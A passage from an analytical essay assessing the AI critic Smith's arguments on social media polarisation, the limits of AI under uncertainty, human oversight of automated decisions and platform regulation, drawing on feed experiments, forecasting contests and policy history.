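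In another simulation, *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) gave simulated people no motive except accuracy and let them judge how reliable their sources were. The simulated people still polarised, and communication did more harm in larger networks. Smith's result concerns the number of contacts per person rather than network size, so this does not directly contradict it. But it does show that "definitely" is too strong a word for a finding that depends on how simulated users decide whom to trust. The advice may be good, but it needs evidence from real users.

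### Experiments on real feeds

The best evidence of that kind is an experiment on Facebook. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, recruited American users in February and March 2018, and 37,494 completed a first survey. He randomly offered some users subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and others subscriptions to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. A control group got no offer. About half of those with an offer accepted at least one outlet, and Facebook's algorithm then selected which of those outlets' posts they saw. About two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey.

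People offered outlets from the other side became slightly less hostile to the opposing party than people offered outlets from their own side. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.06 for those who subscribed. Levy also asked people to rate both parties from 0 to 100. Among subscribers, the gap between the two ratings shrank by 0.96 points. Among Americans in general, it grew by between 3.83 and 10.52 points from 1996 to 2016, depending on the sample. Subscribing, which took one click on a survey page, therefore undid roughly a tenth to a quarter of that growth, at least for two months. Political opinions did not measurably change.

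Levy also tested whether the algorithm narrows what people see. About 1,800 participants installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. Those who had subscribed to opposing outlets saw substantially fewer posts from them than other participants saw from outlets on their own side. Part of the gap arose because they subscribed to fewer outlets and used Facebook less, but the algorithm accounted for some of it. This supports both steps of Smith's argument, since Facebook filtered out some opposing news and such news made people a little less hostile. It also supports his advice to open up one's connections, although the participants added newspapers and broadcasters rather than unblocking acquaintances, who might reply to them.

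Later large experiments gave less support to Smith's argument. Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed the feeds of consenting users around the 2020 US election and published the results in four papers in July 2023. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), they replaced the ranking algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Another experiment removed posts that friends had reshared. Reason (2023) quotes the conclusion in Science that these changes "did not reduce polarization or improve political knowledge". A further experiment showed Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources, which also had no effect on polarisation.

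Marco Bastos, a media researcher at University College Dublin, criticised this work in AlgorithmWatch's *Social media algorithms are harmless, or are they?*. He objected that three months was too short to expect people to report new political attitudes, that the participants were all volunteers and that the results apply only to the United States. He also thought the researchers had played down their findings on behaviour, including that the algorithm favoured like-minded sources over opposing ones.

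Some of this is persuasive. Three months with a different feed may not undo years with the old one, and the participants' friends presumably kept the usual algorithm, so the experiments could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. That matters for Smith, whose account relies on feedback between users. But Bastos is wrong to suggest that using surveys and volunteers prevents the studies from establishing a cause. They can establish one because the researchers decided who got which feed. Medical trials also use volunteers and ask them how they feel.

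The results also conflict with Levy's less than they seem to. According to AlgorithmWatch, people with the newest-first feed saw less from both like-minded and opposing sources. Levy's participants gained sources from the other side, which is closer to what Smith recommends. Levy's effect was also so small that another experiment could easily miss a similar one.

Since then, researchers have found a way to change feeds without a platform's help. In *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, Becker (2025) describes an experiment, published in Science in November 2025, that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X as they scrolled. Becker, who studies antisemitism at New York University, considers it some of the clearest evidence yet that social media algorithms affect polarisation. The experiment counts against the view, which some readers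 took from the 2023 papers, that the order of posts makes no difference.

Platforms may divide people even without such effects. Richter's *Don't blame the algorithms for online polarization* (2025) reports on tests with virtual social media users in which echo chambers and extreme voices always emerged. Virtual users are only as realistic as the rules or programs that drive them, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment on people. But it agrees with Smith's model, in which a population stays divided without a ranking algorithm. If that is also true of real users, a platform that dropped its ranking algorithm would remove one cause of polarisation but leave another.

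## The limits of AI and how Smith would have it used and governed

Besides criticizing how AI treats people, Smith thinks that some decisions are beyond any program working alone, because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. In *Idealizations of Uncertainty, and Lessons from Artificial Intelligence* (Smith, 2016), he made this case to economists, whose models he thinks have the same problem.

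### Risk and uncertainty

The paper relies on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, which can be given a probability, and uncertainty, which cannot. A casino faces risk because it doesn't know where the roulette ball will land but does know that the chance of red on a European wheel is 18 in 37. John Maynard Keynes's examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. He thought there was no basis for calculating a probability in such cases.

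In an earlier version of the paper, Smith (2015) complains that researchers often ignore this distinction by assuming that people hold subjective probabilities, an idea he traces to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage showed in 1954 that someone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had given every outcome a probability. If you would pay up to 30 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if war breaks out, you are treating the chance of war as 30 percent. On this view, Keynes's uncertainty becomes ordinary risk, because your choices supply the missing probability.

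In a blog post about the paper, *Uncertainty has become a Wishful Mnemonic*, Smith objects that there is no evidence that humans reason with probabilities and much evidence that they don't. A wishful mnemonic is a word for a human characteristic that programmers apply to something in a computer without showing that the two are alike. He thinks "uncertainty" is a wishful mnemonic when it refers to a probability.

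A 1961 example from Daniel Ellsberg supports him. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that they think red is more likely. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies the opposite, because yellow counts equally in both bets. No set of probabilities fits both choices. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

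Savage's defenders can reply that his theory describes how people should choose, and that people who choose otherwise are making a mistake. Smith himself says that in engineering it doesn't matter whether a program thinks as people do, as long as it is useful. Ellsberg's urn is therefore a problem for economists who model people, but it doesn't show that AI has limits.

Smith also argues that AI depends on listing every future possibility and then searching and calculating over the list. He writes that decisions made only by fixed rules or probabilities are "bound to be brittle", meaning they fail when something happens that the designers left out. He considers human judgement relatively robust, despite its problems.

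### Simple rules that work

Smith and 12 others wrote a manifesto on the same subject, *Uncertainty, Decision Science, and Policy Making* (Tuckett, Mandel and colleagues, 2015). It argues that economists' models failed in the 2008 financial crisis partly because they assumed people always know enough to find the best choice. It recommends studying how people actually decide when they don't know enough, including by using rules of thumb.

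One of their examples comes from a Michigan hospital, where doctors were sending about 90 percent of patients with severe chest pain to the coronary care unit, though only a quarter of those patients were having a heart attack. Researchers first tried a statistical formula that required doctors to look up some 50 probabilities on a chart and use a pocket calculator. They also tried a "fast-and-frugal tree", a short series of yes-or-no questions that stops as soon as one answer is enough to decide. The tree missed fewer heart attacks and nearly halved the doctors' rate of false alarms.

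Short trees can outperform complex methods because they need less data. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so a hospital with records of 1,000 patients has on average fewer than one patient per combination. A fast-and-frugal tree with ten questions has only 11 endings. In 30 other classification problems, complex methods fitted the existing data best, but the trees predicted new cases about as well as the complex methods did.

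This is awkward for the argument of *Rage Inside the Machine*. The tree reduces a patient to a few variables and judges them in advance, which is what Smith calls prejudice, yet patients were better off with it than with doctors who were free to consider everything. The manifesto even says that "models must simplify", but objects to models that leave out the wrong things. That seems a better standard than the book's, and one can apply it by checking what happens to people, as the researchers in Michigan did.

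### A person between the program and the decision

Smith takes his practical lesson from expert systems, programs that AI researchers built mainly in the 1970s and 1980s by interviewing experts and trying to turn their knowledge into rules. He told The Purple Principle that this largely failed because getting the knowledge out of experts' heads was hard and extremely expensive. Users came to call the programs "decision support systems" and learned, as he writes in the blog post, that "you gotta put a person between the AI and the real decision".

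The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how much this leaves open. In his 2019 blog post *A.I.*, Smith explains that Boeing had fitted the 737 with more powerful engines, mounted further forward and higher up, and that these tended to push the nose up. To prevent a stall, the company added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor, and the crew's operations manual did not describe it. Investigators found that false sensor readings had repeatedly triggered MCAS on both flights.

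Smith concludes that AI will always need human insight, but the people in both cockpits also needed to know what the software was doing and have enough time to overrule it. Bank clerks who approve a program's refusals at a rate of one every ten seconds are in a similar position, as are the applicants.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions that are fully automated. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 12th February 2020*, 2020), a speaker objected that few highly significant decisions are fully automated, and argued that the law should also cover those in which AI plays only a part, as when it helps officials detect child abuse. The EU's highest court partly closed this gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Britain has since loosened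 its own version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more automated decisions but requires safeguards, including a way to contest them and obtain human intervention.

Smith contributed comments to UCL's written evidence for a House of Commons inquiry into algorithms in public decision-making. According to IMA's *The Debate about Algorithms*, the inquiry began on 28 February 2017 and ended that April when Parliament voted for an early election, though some biographies date Smith's contribution to 2015. The committee relaunched the inquiry in September (Crick 2017, *Commons Select Committee inquiry*), and UCL submitted evidence to that one as well. Smith says many UCL authors contributed, so the evidence is a poor guide to his own views.

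*How should the Government ensure responsible use of algorithms?*, a summary of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's 2018 report, recommends that a new government centre study how algorithms could be explained well enough for a reasonable person to challenge a decision. Such explanations would help a refused applicant more than an uninformed clerk would.

### Forecasting

Some of Smith's claims about AI's limits are now testable. AFP (October 2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question,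 a statistical tie. In spring 2025 their lead had been about 20 points.

Forecasting contests regularly include questions about wars, elections and prices, which are similar to Keynes's examples. If events that a forecaster rates at 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time, those numbers are informative, even if no one can calculate them the way one calculates roulette odds. Smith's claim that people are more robust than programs also looks weaker when the best human forecasters can only match the programs.

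But someone has to write each question in such a contest beforehand, with a closing date and a list of possible answers. An airline planning in 2018 could have asked a bot how many passengers it would carry in 2020, but the airline probably wouldn't have thought to ask whether governments would close their borders. Keynes was also thinking about copper prices twenty years ahead, and nobody can yet check a bot's forecast for 2046. The contests therefore don't refute the part of Smith's claim about noticing which questions matter and making plans that last for decades, though they also don't show that people are better at this than AI.

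His description of how AI works is also dated. It fits a chess program, which searches through legal moves, or an expert system with a fixed set of rules. A large language model, however, can suggest possibilities that its user never listed. Its answers may still be overconfident, and Skidelsky (2026), in *Keynes for Our Times*, complains that AI's pronouncements are clear, confident and often wrong. Flynn (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, summarises a paper in which Sylvie Delacroix and colleagues argue that AI for professionals needs ways to express uncertainty beyond attaching a number to an answer. A doctor, for example, may need to hear that a case doesn't fit any of the usual categories, which "62 percent" doesn't convey.

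One of Smith's own projects suggests that even crude programs can help with Keynes's kind of uncertainty. According to the manifesto, a UCL team counted words expressing excitement and anxiety in an archive of more than 14 million Reuters news documents. In the American stories, excitement began to fall relative to anxiety well before the economy shrank in 2008, while economists were still forecasting growth. Smith says later work with the Bank of England shows that feelings about such stories affect the economy rather than the other way around. The timing alone can't prove that, since reporters may simply have noticed the trouble early. The team also did the analysis after the crisis, knowing what had happened. Still, a program that only counted two kinds of words seems to have picked up something the experts missed.

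### Language, hype and superintelligence

In 2020 Smith told The Purple Principle that Facebook's and Twitter's translations of posts "are terrible" because speech is highly idiomatic. That is out of date for the major languages, since current language models usually translate everyday posts fluently and recognise common idioms. They do worse in languages with little text to train on.

Smith's blog gives other examples from the same period. His wife, a travel writer, wrote a Guardian article about Venetians protesting against cruise ships, and an algorithm placed an advertisement in it that he found comically unsuitable. Another program distinguished satirical news from real but absurd news 90 percent of the time, and the words it found most typical of the real stories were "Florida", "cops" and "arrested". Smith says such programs read text without understanding it, which was a fair description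 of software that relied on keywords. A current model could explain why an article about those protests is a bad place to sell a cruise. Philosophers can still dispute whether that is understanding, but idioms and irony are no longer examples of what programs can't handle.

He was equally sceptical about superintelligence. At a London event in February 2017, he appeared with one speaker who believed that computers would become artists and another who, Smith says, wanted to live forever. He called himself "the nay-sayer". He wrote afterwards that AI "may likely never be human equivalent in the ways that matter", but that AIs were "already our overlords". He thinks a program can have power over people without being very intelligent, if people let it make decisions. That point has held up better than his prediction as AI has progressed since 2017, but it is no reason to dismiss the separate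 danger from programs that are more capable than people.

Smith also dislikes hype from AI's critics. When the BBC published a video about how apps hook their users by manipulating brain chemicals, he called it "neuro-bullshit" and insisted that people are not machines that can be simply manipulated. He might have applied the same scepticism to his own example of Cambridge Analytica.

Smith was still measured about AI when he worked at Digital Catapult, the technology centre that appointed him in 2021. In Sync NI's *The era of AI appraisal*, he acknowledged talk of the limits of "deep" AI and a fall in investment, but said the technology would clearly remain prominent. No public statement by him on ChatGPT or its successors has been found, so it is unclear whether they have changed his view.

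### Platforms as media companies

Smith's main proposal for governments is to regulate Facebook, Twitter and to some extent Google as media companies. He says they should be treated this way because their content goes out to many people, even though it also comes from many people. His interviewer suggested that the television network ABC couldn't broadcast overt hate speech on its nightly news, and Smith agreed. But American law has no general ban on hate speech on television, and the First Amendment protects most of it. ABC avoids it because its editors, advertisers and viewers would object.

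Treating platforms as publishers would make them liable for their users' posts. A newspaper can be sued over a defamatory letter it prints, but a 1996 American law generally protects platforms from being sued over what users post. Without that protection, platforms would have to check billions of posts and would probably delete many harmless ones to be safe. Britain has chosen something in between. Its Online Safety Act 2023 put Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, in charge of regulating social media too, but Ofcom mostly judges whether a platform has adequate systems for dealing with illegal content and protecting children. This is close to what Smith asks for, without making Facebook answer for each post as an editor would.

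### News that people don't usually want

Smith would also like platforms to offer a less personalised feed as a public service, in effect telling users, "I'm going to show you news that you don't usually want." The EU's Digital Services Act partly meets this aim by requiring platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling. But users have to choose it, and a feed of the newest posts is enough to comply. In the 2020 election experiments, that kind of feed showed people more untrustworthy content and did not reduce polarisation. Smith's version would need someone to select the news, as a public broadcaster does, and many people would distrust whoever did it.

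When Facebook asked people to accept new terms in 2018, Smith urged them not to let it use data about their religion, politics and sexual preferences, and to refuse targeted advertising and face recognition, citing preliminary mathematical results from a student's work. The Digital Services Act has since banned advertisements that rely on profiling with sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. The ban protects people who never open their settings, though it doesn't necessarily make their news more varied.

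### The Fairness Doctrine

Smith's model for mixing audiences is the Fairness Doctrine, which the US government applied to radio and television stations from 1949 to 1987. It required them to cover controversial public issues and to include contrasting views. Smith says it demanded a diversity of opinions on every licensed broadcast, but a station could air contrasting views in separate programmes. The doctrine also wouldn't have applied to Fox News and MSNBC, whose separate audiences he complains about, because they are cable channels and it applied to broadcasters on the public airwaves.

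Smith says of the Fairness Doctrine's abolition, "I defy anyone to say that the outcome has been positive". The doctrine's opponents do say so, arguing that stations used to avoid controversial subjects so as not to owe anyone airtime, and that talk radio grew quickly after 1987. Much of that growth was in partisan shows, so Smith could also cite it as evidence for his view.

The shortage of channels probably did more to mix audiences than the fairness doctrine did. When most Americans had three networks to choose from, Democrats and Republicans watched the same news whether or not it was balanced. The Supreme Court also upheld the doctrine in 1969 because there were too few frequencies for everyone. That reasoning doesn't apply to the internet, and in 2024 a majority of the court treated a platform's selection of posts as protected speech.

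Community Notes, a voluntary system on X (formerly Twitter), comes closer to what Smith wants. Users can add corrections to misleading posts, and an algorithm publishes a note only if people who have usually disagreed with each other rate it helpful. This fits Smith's 2019 call for algorithms that promote "true diversity instead of polarization", although it applies only to the notes and not to the rest of the feed.

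### Methods that fail differently

Smith wants engineers and governments to combine different methods, as aircraft designers do. For example, a lender could have a statistical program, a set of written rules and a loan officer each assess an application. The benefit depends on how often the three make the same mistake. Suppose two checks each miss 1 error in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss 1 error in 10,000. If a tenth of each check's failures have a common cause that defeats both, both will miss about 11 errors in 10,000.

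Common causes of failure are hard to avoid. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. Two hiring programs that learned from the same employer's past decisions would probably share its prejudices. A loan officer who sees the program's answer before reading the application isn't an independent check either. Smith's advice is sound engineering, but someone has to test whether the methods fail differently. Agreeing on what counts as a failure is even harder in politics, where he also recommends this approach.

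### More human conversation online

The rest of Smith's advice is for individuals. He tells people to read an article before sharing it, to get to know the names of the journalists they share, and to comment in as much detail as they can, because he believes communication becomes more dangerous the further it gets from meeting face to face. When he got his first job, his father told him, "don't send me memos," and Smith considers a tweet even worse than a memo. The UNSW Centre for Ideas, in its listing for his 2020 talk in Australia, describes people as being forced to adapt to technology when technology should adapt to them.

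Reading first is the easiest of these to encourage. In 2020 Twitter began asking some users whether they wanted to open an article before sharing it, and reported that people opened articles 40 percent more often after seeing the question. That doesn't show that they became less hostile. Detailed comments take more effort and can backfire, because a ranking algorithm that counts replies may spread an offensive post further when people answer it thoughtfully. A language model can also now write a long, considerate reply in seconds, so detail is no longer much evidence that a person wrote it. Smith also recommends knowing the author, which is harder to fake.
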